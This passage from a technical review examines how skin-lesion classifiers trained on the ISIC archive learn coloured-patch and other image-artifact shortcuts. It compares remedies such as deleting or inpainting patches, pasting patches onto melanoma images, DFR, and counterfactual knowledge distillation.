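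The two teams may have inserted the patches differently, in ways that neither paper describes. Le and colleagues seem to have kept images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, but Nauta and colleagues found that this makes little difference. The size and position of the patches could matter more, as could cropping, because a crop that removes the border of an image would cut off part of the patch. Training could also explain the different results, since the two ResNet-50 experiments used different splits and possibly different settings. The published information is not enough to choose between these explanations.

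Three of the four experiments point to a serious failure, but the four are not independent. All use the same insertion method and share an author, Christin Seifert, and two use the same edited images. They show that ordinary training on ISIC can produce a classifier that misses most cancers beside pasted patches, but not how often this happens.

### What a pasted patch measures

A patch may lower the malignancy score because the classifier has learned to associate patches with benign lesions, because the patch hides skin, or because the image is unlike those used in training. These effects may also combine. Inpainting the covered area estimates the effect of hiding the skin. The other two effects are harder to separate because the ordinary classifier was trained on thousands of patches, but none beside a malignant lesion.

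A classifier that has never seen a patch is a useful comparison because it cannot have learned to associate patches with a diagnosis. When Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images without patches, inserting patches still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Unfamiliarity may therefore also explain some of the ordinary classifier's drop. Subtracting one drop from the other would not give the exact effect of the shortcut, though, because patches are new only to the retrained classifier.

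PIP-Net provides evidence in the other direction. Its final score is a sum of contributions from image parts, and 43 of the parts it had learned corresponded to coloured patches. Switching these off raised accuracy on the same edited images from 9.1% to 65.7%, close to the 69.3% that the adjusted network achieved without patches. The edited images were therefore still recognisable as malignant, and most of PIP-Net's failure came from what it had learned about patches.

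Researchers can also vary how often an artifact appears in training. A learned shortcut should grow stronger as the artifact becomes more common, whereas a reaction to unfamiliar images should already be present when the artifact never appears in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with everyday photographs. The researchers added a coloured square to between 0% and 95% of the dog training images, then pasted the same square onto test images of ships. Accuracy on these ships fell as the square became more common in the dog training images. Accuracy also fell on dogs without the square, because the network had learned to rely on the square to recognise dogs.

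In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the dermoscopic melanoma images from ISIC 2019 and trained a VGG16 at each level. No images of other diagnoses had the lens in training, so every group that combined another diagnosis with the lens was empty. The networks relied on the lens more as its frequency increased. Networks trained with and without the lens both represented it in their early layers, but the network trained without it filtered it out before the final layers.

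Tests that look for an artifact inside a network instead of changing the image can mislead. A common method, the linear probe, checks whether a simple classifier can recover the artifact from a layer's output. Rane and colleagues found that probes assigned up to 12% of the total importance to the lens in the network that had never seen it, because the lens was correlated with melanoma in the test images. Their own method, which accounts for such correlations, assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

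No one appears to have run this kind of series with the real ISIC patches, training networks on increasing shares of the benign images with patches and testing them all on the same pasted images. Pasting patches beside benign lesions as well, or replacing one real patch with another, would show how much the pasting itself affects the results.

The DecoyDERM benchmark in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by adding a small coloured patch to a corner of every skin image, in both training and testing. The colour predicts the diagnosis in training but not in testing. The network has therefore already seen patches with every diagnosis, and only the pairing of colour and diagnosis is new. However, the experiment measures reliance on an invented shortcut, not on the one in the archive.

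Even a perfectly realistic pasted patch would reproduce only some features of the missing group, because the melanoma image keeps its original scale, camera and lighting rather than those of the SONIC images. If a classifier also associates the SONIC camera or scale with benign lesions, it could do worse on a real melanoma photographed by the SONIC method than on a melanoma with a pasted patch. The insertion test measures the effect of the patch alone, so it is good evidence of a shortcut but a poor estimate of accuracy in a future clinic.

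### Would a clinic ever see this combination?

The coloured patches were stickers from a study of schoolchildren, so a clinic that does not use them will never photograph a melanoma beside one. This is a reasonable objection to treating a sensitivity of 0.191 as a forecast. If a share π of melanomas had a patch beside them, and real patches acted like pasted ones, the VGG16's overall sensitivity would be

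0.886 − 0.695 · π

The loss would be 0.7 percentage points at a share of 1% and 7 points at a share of 10%. Even if the average loss is small, it falls entirely on the patients with patches, whose cancers the classifier would detect about one time in five instead of nearly nine times in ten.

A melanoma could still be photographed with a patch. Nauta and colleagues point out that in practice a patch may be in the picture before anyone knows the diagnosis. A clinic monitoring suspicious moles could use patches as SONIC did, and some of those moles would turn out to be melanomas.

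The patches also matter to a clinic that never uses them, because they make the published accuracy misleading. The VGG16 had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set but 0.537 on images without patches, the only kind such a clinic would have. The clinic should therefore expect about 463 false alarms per 1,000 benign lesions instead of 250. Some of this difference arises because the SONIC moles are easier to classify, but the specificity on the full test set is still the wrong estimate for this clinic. Calculating the patch-free figure requires no edited images.

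Other artifacts are common in clinics. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) presents results on real images from the ISIC 2019 competition. Average sensitivity was 0.70 for melanoma but 0.53 for melanomas with pen markings. In the training data, pen markings were more common with actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma, so networks may have learned to associate ink with those diagnoses instead of melanoma. The comparison involves different lesions, so the melanomas with pen markings may also have been harder to recognise.

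### Tests of newer models

Foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets before adapting them to particular tasks, can have similar problems. *From What to How* (2025) tests a melanoma classifier built on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. Two of the internal components with the most influence on its output responded to red or pink backgrounds. Artificially changing the red colouring in the test images had these effects on accuracy:

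| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%. The colour mainly pushed predictions towards "not melanoma", so most of the added errors were missed cancers. Redness is a less clear-cut shortcut than a sticker because it can belong to the skin or the lesion and have medical meaning.

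For large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, outsiders usually cannot count the groups in the training data. They can still edit the test images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test for reliance on surgical ink. The researchers generated artificial images of light and dark skin and added four purple dots at random positions to each. They then calculated

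Δ = mean log P(malignant) with dots − mean log P(malignant) without dots

separately for each skin type. A positive Δ means that the dots make the model more likely to call the lesion malignant, and comparing the two values shows whether the effect depends on skin colour. The researchers ran the test with and without worked examples in the prompt. The design requires no photographs of a rare combination, but artificial skin adds another source of unfamiliarity.

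Recent benchmarks still often leave out the missing ISIC group, melanomas beside patches. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* uses DecoyDERM and the ISIC images, but it includes only the three existing ISIC groups, so its results do not cover the missing one. The CLIP and multimodal experiments change redness and purple dots, so they do not cover it either.

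## Removing the artifact from the training images

A classifier cannot learn to associate patches with benign lesions if its training images contain no patches. Researchers can simply delete every image with a patch or paint artificial skin over the patches, but neither method adds evidence that a melanoma can lie beside a patch.

### Deleting the images with patches

Rieger and colleagues tested deletion in 2020 to compare it with CDEP, their method of penalising a network for using the patch. They trained one VGG16 on all the images and another only on images without patches. F1 in the table combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct. The figures are averages over three runs.

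| Training images | AUC, patch-free test images | F1, patch-free test images | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Only those without patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The standard deviations are below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1, so deletion improved F1 slightly and made little or no difference to AUC. Yet it removed nearly half of the benign images. One likely reason is that deletion keeps all the malignant images, which are scarce. Another is that a network that relies on the patch learns little about lesions from images with patches.

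The overall AUC of 0.93 also shows how easy the deleted images are to classify. It is an average of the AUCs for benign lesions with and without patches, so if the AUC without patches is 0.88, the AUC with patches must be about 0.98 or 0.99. A network trained on images without patches therefore still ranked almost every malignant lesion above almost every benign lesion with a patch. The children's moles may look harmless, or the unfamiliar patches may happen to lower the malignancy score.

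Deletion has a drawback that these scores do not measure. Nearly all the deleted images come from SONIC, the study of schoolchildren, so the remaining data contain few children's moles. But deleting SONIC also removes the cues from its camera, its scale and other features of the collection, which editing only the patch cannot do. Deleting the whole collection removes these cues more completely than deleting only the images with patches, because a couple of hundred SONIC images seem to have no visible patch.

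Deleting images is practical only for artifacts that are easy to find and not too common. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for seven artifacts, including patches, in 20,211 images, 19,000 of them from the ISIC 2019 competition. Two automatic detection systems disagreed about patches in only four of those 19,000 images, so sorting images by patch is reliable. But 56.8% of the images contain hair, 37.2% gel bubbles, 32.7% dark corners and 20.3% rulers. Deleting every image with any of these would leave less than half of the dataset.

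### An undefined response to patches

Removing patches from the training images does not teach a network to ignore them. The network's response to a bright elliptical patch depends on features it learned for other purposes, such as detecting edges and colours, and no training image corrects that response if it is wrong.

A classifier trained on images without an artifact can still respond strongly to it. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports tests of a melanoma classifier whose training images had no dark corners, the shadows that a round lens leaves at the edge of an image. On test images with large dark corners, its specificity was 0.01, so it labelled almost every harmless lesion a melanoma. Filling the corners with colours from the surrounding skin raised specificity to 0.50. The paper links the false alarms to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas. The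 network may have treated black corners much like black pigment.

Rieger and colleagues did not test their patch-free network on malignant lesions with patches, so nobody knows whether it would detect them. Its AUC of 0.88 applies to clinics that never use patches. For those clinics, deletion is an easy and adequate solution to the patch problem.

### Painting over the patches

In 2021, Nauta and colleagues kept the images with patches and replaced the patches with artificial skin. They used the same masks and inpainting network as in their removal test, but edited the training images. The masks, from Rieger and colleagues, cover the image segments whose colour differs strongly from a typical light skin tone, and a 9×9-pixel elliptical brush widened each mask by about four pixels in every direction. Nauta and colleagues then trained a new VGG16 on the edited images with the original labels.

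The new network differs from the ordinary one only in its training images. These are the results at the threshold of 0.4:

| Test images | Measure | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted over | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
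| Malignant, before inserting a patch | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Retraining hardly changed how well the network separated the diagnoses in ordinary images. On patch-free images, sensitivity fell by 3.4 points and specificity rose by 4.9 points, which is similar to the effect of raising the threshold.

The large improvement is in the last row, where the retrained network detected about 185 of the 361 cancers beside inserted patches, compared with 69 for the ordinary network. It detected about 303 of the same cancers without patches, so it still missed about 118 more when patches were added. Many of its scores for the images with patches were close to the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could change the sensitivity of 0.512 considerably.

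The patch still misleads the retrained network on malignant images, the only images that can reveal this error. Nauta and colleagues found it promising that the network classified benign lesions with patches correctly whether or not they painted over the patch, but a network that classified every lesion beside a patch as benign would also have a specificity of 0.999 on those images.

### Why the repair is incomplete

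Like a network trained after deletion, the retrained network has never seen a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the remaining drop. But unfamiliarity alone does not predict which way an artifact will shift a network's output. Dark corners shifted a network towards "melanoma", while patches shifted this one towards "benign" in 93.4% of the malignant images.

Patches that the masks missed could explain the direction. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, built a similar colour-based program for the ISIC stickers and measured its recall at 86.7%, so it missed about 13% of the stickers. Any patch the mask misses stays in the training set with a benign label. In the three-number model described earlier, with its penalty on large parameters, painting over nine patches in ten would still leave about a quarter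 of the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues do not report how many patches their masks missed, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

Artificial skin changes the scores of malignant images far less than patches do, so a clinic could paint it over patches in new images before classifying them. This would require a reliable mask for every new image, and it would fail wherever the masking program missed a patch.

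### Artificial skin as a new shortcut

Painting over the patches also creates a new cue. All 8,973 inpainted areas are in benign images, so the count table keeps its shape:

| | No inpainted area | Inpainted area |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10,325 | 8,973 |
| Malignant | 2,506 | 0 |

After inpainting, the empty group is "malignant with inpainted area". If the network can detect the artificial skin, it can use that skin exactly as it used the patch. The main advantage of inpainting is that artificial skin is harder to detect than a bright patch, but the network may still detect traces that people cannot see.

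Nauta and colleagues recognised this risk and found little evidence of it, but their results hint at it. In their check with randomly inpainted ellipses, the ordinary network's sensitivity fell by 3.2 percentage points. The retrained network's sensitivity fell by 7.5 points, from 0.868 to 0.793, while its specificity rose from 0.586 to 0.632. Artificial skin thus made both networks more likely to predict "benign", but the effect was about twice as large for the network whose training images linked artificial skin with benign lesions. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the difference could be due to chance.

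The inpainted images were almost unchanged by a standard measure, with a median structural similarity to the originals of 0.978, where 1 means identical. A high score does not guarantee that an edit leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

Newer inpainting tools may leave clearer traces. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed with everyday photographs that latent diffusion, a common technique in image generators, subtly alters the whole picture, not just the masked area. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask reduced one detector's accuracy from 97.6% to 58.4%. Anyone who uses such a tool on skin images should also restore these pixels, although this does not remove traces inside the mask.

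### Inpainting both classes

Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set if the new cue becomes a problem. They did not test this, and no later study of the ISIC patches appears to have done so.

The idea works only with the right proportions. Inpainting is uninformative about the diagnosis if

P(inpainted | malignant) = P(inpainted | benign)

In the ISIC data, 46.5% of benign images contain a patch to inpaint, so researchers would need to inpaint the same share of malignant images, about 1,165 of 2,506, and no further benign ones. Inpainting a random 20% of all patch-free images would not be enough, because 57% of benign images would then have an inpainted area but only 20% of malignant ones. The inpainted areas also have to match in shape and position across the two classes, which researchers could achieve by reusing real patch masks on the malignant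 images. A fair test would train one network with inpainting only in benign images and another with balanced inpainting, then compare how inpainted skin in new images affects each network's predictions.

SPIRE, a method from Plumb and colleagues, edits equal numbers of images from both classes where possible, so that a model cannot infer the label from traces of editing. In a preliminary test on everyday photographs, plain grey boxes worked about as well as inpainting, with balanced accuracies of 70.4% and 70.2%, so balancing the edits may matter more than making them realistic.

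SPIRE cannot fully apply this principle to ISIC, because removing a sticker does not turn a benign lesion into a malignant one. SPIRE removes the sticker from every image that has one and adds a sticker to every image that does not. All the removal traces are still in benign images, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge for this kind of dataset. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 71.0% to 76.4% on a balanced mix of the four groups. The malignant test images with stickers were also edited, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of edit. Because SPIRE also adds stickers, it is impossible to tell how much removal contributed.

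### Cues that remain after removal

Even perfect inpainting would leave the other differences between SONIC and the rest of the archive. The retrained network's specificity was 0.993 on benign lesions with inpainted patches but 0.586 on benign lesions photographed without a patch. Traces of inpainting may explain some of this gap, but so may the camera, the children's moles, and the smaller scale that Heo and colleagues noticed in the patch images.

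Small areas of background can also carry information about the diagnosis. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), networks classified skin lesions from 20×20-pixel squares cut from the corners or centre of ISIC images. Their accuracy was about 63%, above chance, although most of the squares showed only skin or black background. The experiment shows that the rest of an image can still be informative after one visible object is removed, but it does not identify the cue the networks used.

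A small repair experiment shows why it is important to look at each group separately. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, covered patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the same image. They then used a few of these cleaned images to adjust the last convolutional layer of an EfficientNet-B4 that they had already trained on ISIC. The accuracies (%) on benign lesions were:

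| | Without patch | With patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| 10 cleaned images | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| 20 cleaned images | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |

With 20 cleaned images, the gap more than halved, but only because accuracy fell in both groups, and more sharply in the one with patches. The network depended less on the patch but was also worse at recognising benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues avoided this loss by training on thousands of inpainted images, but they had to train an inpainting network and a new classifier.

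### Recent work on artifact removal and diagnosis

Most studies of artifact removal measure image quality rather than diagnostic accuracy. The review *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) covers 18 studies that used diffusion models to remove artifacts from medical images, and summarises their results with scores such as structural similarity. Another recent review, *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification*, warns that vessels and pigment networks can resemble hair, so a hair-removal program may erase signs of disease.

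In *Less Is More*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how image preparation affects diagnosis by training the same small network on differently prepared versions of HAM10000. They kept all images of a lesion in the same part of the split. Their main score was macro-F1, the average F1 over the seven diagnoses. Removing hair by inpainting and then increasing the contrast lowered macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.636, averaged over three runs. In single runs, hair removal alone lowered it from 0.680 to 0.644. Cropping around the lesion instead raised it from 0.680 to 0.695, but that difference is too small to interpret from one run.

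Their cropping kept at least half of the image, so a patch near the lesion could remain, whereas NoiseCrop hides everything outside the lesion. The lower scores after hair removal are also ambiguous. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so scores may have fallen because the program erased signs of disease or because it erased a shortcut that predicted the diagnosis in both sets. Distinguishing these explanations requires test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis.

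*MaskMedPaint* (2024) includes such a test for rulers. The method keeps the lesion and redraws its surroundings with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The test used ISIC images with an extreme link between rulers and malignancy. Other methods had accuracies above 0.9 on data with the training bias but below 0.2 on the target data, much worse than guessing. Adding the redrawn images to the training set brought the classifier closer to an "oracle" that did not depend on rulers. The generator removed the ruler from only 46.9% of malignant images and added one to 39.3% of benign images, so the edits weakened the link without eliminating it. Because both classes contained redrawn images, generated skin alone did not reveal the diagnosis.

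Researchers can now repeat such tests with better data. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) provides masks for artifacts in the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, of which 9,187 have dark corners, 3,445 have rulers and 621 have ink. Unlike the labels in *DermArtifactDB*, these masks show which pixels to replace. They do not cover coloured patches, and Wegley and colleagues have not yet reported whether removing the masked artifacts improves diagnosis.

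## Making images for the missing group

Removing patches from the training data does not teach a classifier how to respond to them. *S²COPE* (2026), for example, discovers visual concepts such as "green circular patch" in ISIC images and uses them to filter images with patches out of the training set. Without the filter, inserting a patch made the classifier miss 74.9% of the cancers it had previously detected. With the filter, it still missed 59.9%, perhaps partly because the filter found only 83.4% of the images with artifacts. The alternative is to make images of melanomas beside patches and add them to the training set.

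### What a constructed image adds

The simplest method copies a patch from a benign image onto a malignant one:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · c

Here x is the malignant image, c is the benign image that supplies the patch, and m is a mask that is 1 on the patch's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The new image x′ keeps the label of x. This assumes that the patch can change while the diagnosis stays the same, which cannot be confirmed from the archive. The assumption is very safe for a sticker, because a sticker does not alter a lesion's cells, but it is less safe for a chest drain. The lung may have expanded since doctors inserted the drain, so an X-ray with the drain erased does not show the patient before treatment.

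In the three-number model described earlier, pasted images supply the missing term p − 1, which pushes v back up. Suppose that lesions of each diagnosis look the same with and without a patch, and that w and b already give correct probabilities for patch-free images. The log loss is then lowest at

v = log(M₁/B₁) − log(M₀/B₀)

where M₁ and B₁ are the weighted numbers of malignant and benign images with patches, and M₀ and B₀ are the numbers without. If M₁ is zero, v has no lowest point and keeps falling. Adding 60 pasted melanomas to the counts of Nauta and colleagues gives v = −3.6. A melanoma with a logit of 2 would still get a probability of only 0.17 beside a patch. To bring v to 0, the pasted group needs the weight of about 2,178 images. Researchers can paste that many or multiply the loss of the 60 by 36.

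The researchers therefore set v when they choose how much weight to give the pasted images. If they choose v = 0, they assume that lesions beside patches are malignant as often as other lesions, which would be true if clinics used patches regardless of diagnosis.

Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions takes little work. The 8,973 patches and 2,506 malignant lesions in the ISIC data give more than 22 million pairs, although in some of them the patch would cover the lesion. But all the pairs use the same 2,506 lesions, so pasting adds no variety to the cancers.

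### Pasted patches and DFR

In 2023, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images to apply DFR to ISIC. They first trained a ResNet-50 on 1,914 malignant and 14,445 benign images, none with pasted patches. They then retrained its last layer on 240 validation images, 60 from each group, including 60 malignant images with pasted patches. The table gives test accuracies (%) and standard deviations over five random seeds.

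| Group | ERM | DFR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 2.4 | −16.6 |
| Benign with patch | 100 ± 0 | 95.8 ± 1.4 | −4.2 |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4 ± 1.4 | 85.8 ± 1.8 | +21.5 |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0 ± 5.2 | 98.6 ± 0.7 | +33.6 |

Much of this change would probably have happened without pasted patches. The training set had about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers. Balancing the classes adds about log 7.5, or 2, to every malignancy logit. A lesion with a predicted malignancy probability of 12% before balancing would now have one of about 50%. Sensitivity rises and specificity falls, as they would with a lower threshold.

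On patch-free images, the network detected 21.5 more cancers per 100, but false alarms rose from 57 to 223 per 1,000 benign lesions. Average accuracy across malignant and benign patch-free lesions increased only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Le and colleagues count malignant lesions without patches as the worst group, so their reported improvement in worst-group accuracy, from 64.4% to 85.8%, comes largely from this trade-off.

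The ERM network had detected about as many cancers with pasted patches as without, so there was little sign of a shortcut to remove for malignant lesions. Class balancing alone should have raised both accuracies to a similar level, but DFR raised accuracy to 98.6% with patches and 85.8% without. The two sets of test images almost certainly show the same 479 lesions, so the difference cannot come from easier cases. The retrained network detected about 61 more cancers when a patch lay beside them. Retraining therefore seems to have made the network treat the patch, or something that accompanies it, as a sign of malignancy.

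The balanced set makes this possible because it has empty groups of its own:

| | No patch | Original patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Malignant | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Every pasted patch is beside a malignant lesion and every original patch is beside a benign one. A network that detects pasting, perhaps from sharp edges or mismatched lighting, can therefore classify all the images with patches without using the lesion. It could also do so without detecting pasting, because among the images with patches, only the benign ones come from SONIC. A last layer that weights the SONIC camera and scale strongly toward "benign", and a patch less strongly toward "malignant", would separate the two groups just as well. This would also explain why specificity fell much less on benign images with patches than on those without.

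These explanations are inferences that Le and colleagues did not test. One useful control would be to retrain the last layer on balanced classes without pasted images. Another would be to paste patches onto benign images too and check whether the network then called those lesions malignant. Kumar and colleagues also pasted patches onto malignant images for both training and testing, so their experiment leaves the same question open. SPIRE largely avoids the problem because it adds stickers to patch-free images of both classes.

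### Neurons that respond to both lesion and patch

Le and colleagues found that, on average, 96% of the weights in the retrained last layer were zero, compared with 65% for Waterbirds. They conclude that DFR identified many irrelevant features, but a zero weight does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. DFR's penalty pushes weights to zero, and 240 images may be too few to support more nonzero weights.

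They then looked at where individual neurons were active. Some responded to the patch or the edge of the image, and DFR had switched these off. It had kept neurons that responded only to the lesion, but also some mixed neurons, which switch from the lesion to the patch when the image contains one.

Retraining the last layer cannot repair such a mixed neuron. The neuron outputs a single number h, which the last layer multiplies by a single weight u. If a large h can come from either a suspicious lesion or a patch, changing u changes the influence of both. Other neurons can offset part of the error, but separating the two signals requires retraining earlier layers. Le and colleagues show the mixed response in selected images but do not report how common it is. Their activation maps for whole images show that the retrained network sometimes still responded to the patch, though less than to the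 lesion.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Pasting requires researchers to know about the artifact beforehand. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a method that uses the biased classifier itself to find out what to change. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) has five steps:

1. Train a classifier, called the student, with ERM, and train an image generator on the same images.
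2. Take an image, choose the other class as the target, and alter the image until the student predicts the target.
3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, who judges whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the student on the larger training set and repeat the process if necessary.

The generator is important in the second step. Changing pixels directly often produces faint noise that flips the prediction but means nothing to a person. In the 2023 version, the generator g turns a list of numbers z into an image g(z), and the algorithm adjusts z instead of the pixels:

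z ← z + η · ∂ log P(target | g(z)) / ∂z

Here η is the step size and P is the student's predicted probability. The altered image stays close to what the generator can produce. Bender and colleagues continued until the student's predicted probability for the target class reached 0.8, because retraining on an image exactly on the decision boundary would hardly change the student.

In ISIC, the process might start with a melanoma that the student classifies correctly. If the student relies on patches, the easiest way to make it predict "benign" may be to draw a patch beside the lesion. A dermatologist would see that the lesion is still a melanoma, so the image would enter the training set as a malignant lesion with a patch. If the algorithm instead made the lesion itself look harmless, the dermatologist would accept the change to benign. The 2023 version adds accepted images to the training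 set with their new label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, which discards accepted images because they mostly belong to groups that already have many images.

The teacher identifies which changes leave the diagnosis unchanged, information that the archive lacks. Researchers can also use the teacher's judgements to decide when to stop, by calculating the feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation images whose change of class the teacher accepts. If the student relies on the disease, the teacher should accept most of these changes. This measure requires no group labels or real images of the missing group.

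### Tests with two empty groups

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on fully confounded data in 2023, using the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA portraits. They made three versions of the data, each with a different shortcut, which was the opacity of a copyright tag, the brightness of the picture or its colour balance. In the most extreme setting, all 16,000 images followed the shortcut, so two of the four groups were empty. The uncorrected networks were almost perfect on validation images with the same bias. On test images with equal numbers in every group, their accuracy fell to as low as 50%, no better than guessing.

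The teacher was an "oracle", a network that was trained on data without the bias and reached 91% accuracy on the balanced test images. CFKD altered 500 images per round, for up to 12 rounds in the most extreme setting. It improved the student for all three shortcuts and brought its accuracy closer to the oracle's. With the brightness shortcut, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on the balanced test, but validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Choosing a model by validation accuracy would therefore have favoured models that relied on the shortcut.

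The groups in this test were empty, but the missing combinations were not very different from the training images. Tag opacity varied continuously, and a threshold of 50% divided the groups. A tag just above the threshold looks almost the same as one just below it, so the two classes nearly overlapped. A coloured patch is either present or absent, so the generator would have to make images that differ more from its training images.

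In 2025, Bender and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 training images from Squares and CelebA Smiling, whose shortcuts are background brightness and watermark opacity. CFKD's performance stayed very stable on Squares and fairly stable on CelebA Smiling as they increased the share of images that followed the shortcut to 100%. Both shortcuts were again continuous, so these results have the same limitation.

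CFKD improved even networks whose training data had no correlation between shortcut and class, so some of its benefit does not come from removing the intended shortcut. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have corrected other, unknown shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that an oracle trained on better data passes on general knowledge about the task.

### Dependence on the teacher and the generator

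A random teacher shows how much the judgements matter. On Squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, accepting or rejecting altered images at random reduced the student to guessing. An oracle, a human and an automatic check based on masks all improved it, and the oracle did best. The automatic check calculates

⟨ |x − x̃|, M ⟩

which adds up the changes between the original image x and the altered image x̃. The mask M is 1 where the relevant feature lies and −1 elsewhere, so a negative total means that most of the change happened outside the relevant area. For ISIC, an outline of the lesion could serve as M, and a newly drawn patch would usually produce a negative total.

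The algorithm that alters the images matters just as much. Bender and colleagues compared four, all of which use diffusion models, generators that turn random noise into an image in many small steps. One of them, FastDiME, comes from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) and uses a mask to confine changes to a small region. The average group accuracies (%) were:

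| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE, which Bender and colleagues used in their main experiments, worked on all three datasets. The other algorithms sometimes failed to converge or kept changing only small features. SCE smooths the student's response to small changes so that the search is less likely to end in meaningless noise. When it makes several versions of one image, it also prevents later versions from changing the same feature.

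Random variations of the training images helped much less. When Bender and colleagues generated them with the same diffusion model, without targeting the student's errors, average group accuracy rose to 54.9% on Squares and 63.1% on CelebA Smiling but stayed at 55.3% on Camelyon17.

Even SCE can fail for no obvious reason. In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. They inspected the generated tissue images and found them plausible, with changes to cells in some and to colour in others. Without expert knowledge of the tissue, they could not tell which images were wrong. They also could not search widely for better settings because CFKD, which needed four generated images for every original, required the most computation of any method in the study.

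Their teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a hospital would lack. Anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. A human expert is the realistic alternative. In 2023, Bender and colleagues tried this with a network that relied on the size of ovarian follicles instead of their cell layers. After three rounds of feedback on 100 altered images each, the algorithm that altered images to flip the network's prediction changed the cells instead of the size. They had no unbiased test set for this experiment, so they could not measure the effect on accuracy.

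### Can a generator draw a combination it never saw?

A generator that reproduced the ISIC archive perfectly would never draw a melanoma beside a patch, because the archive contains no such image. Generators sometimes depart from their training data and draw one, but this tends to happen less often as training improves them.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, measured this with diffusion models trained on fully confounded images. One dataset had 34,998 pictures of simple shapes, in which colour, shape, size and orientation occurred only in fixed combinations. They used a nearly perfect classifier to measure how often the generated shapes had new combinations. Early in training, new combinations were common, but the pictures did not look like the originals. With more training, the pictures became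 realistic and some new combinations remained. After still more training, the generator matched its data almost exactly and new combinations became rare.

The useful stage is therefore partway through training, and finding it for melanomas would be difficult. Scimeca and colleagues could count new combinations because they had a complete set of shapes on which to train a classifier to count them. For ISIC, a dermatologist would have to judge whether an image from a half-trained generator showed a melanoma, a mole or something that does not exist.

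The generated images also had a limited effect on classifiers. Scimeca and colleagues trained sets of 100 networks and rewarded them for disagreeing on 3,000 generated images, so that some would stop using the shortcut. Every network relied on the shortcut without this reward, and adding it made at most 11% of them switch to another feature on the shapes, and at most 23% and 9% on two face datasets. Real images of the missing combinations worked somewhat better, but most networks still used the shortcut.

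Some newer generators take a separate input for each attribute. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadCF, which takes the patient's age, the patient's sex, the X-ray view and the presence of fluid around the lungs, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A user can request any combination of the four attributes, but the training loss covers only combinations that occur in the data, so training doesn't check the images RadCF produces for the others.

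### Generated X-rays

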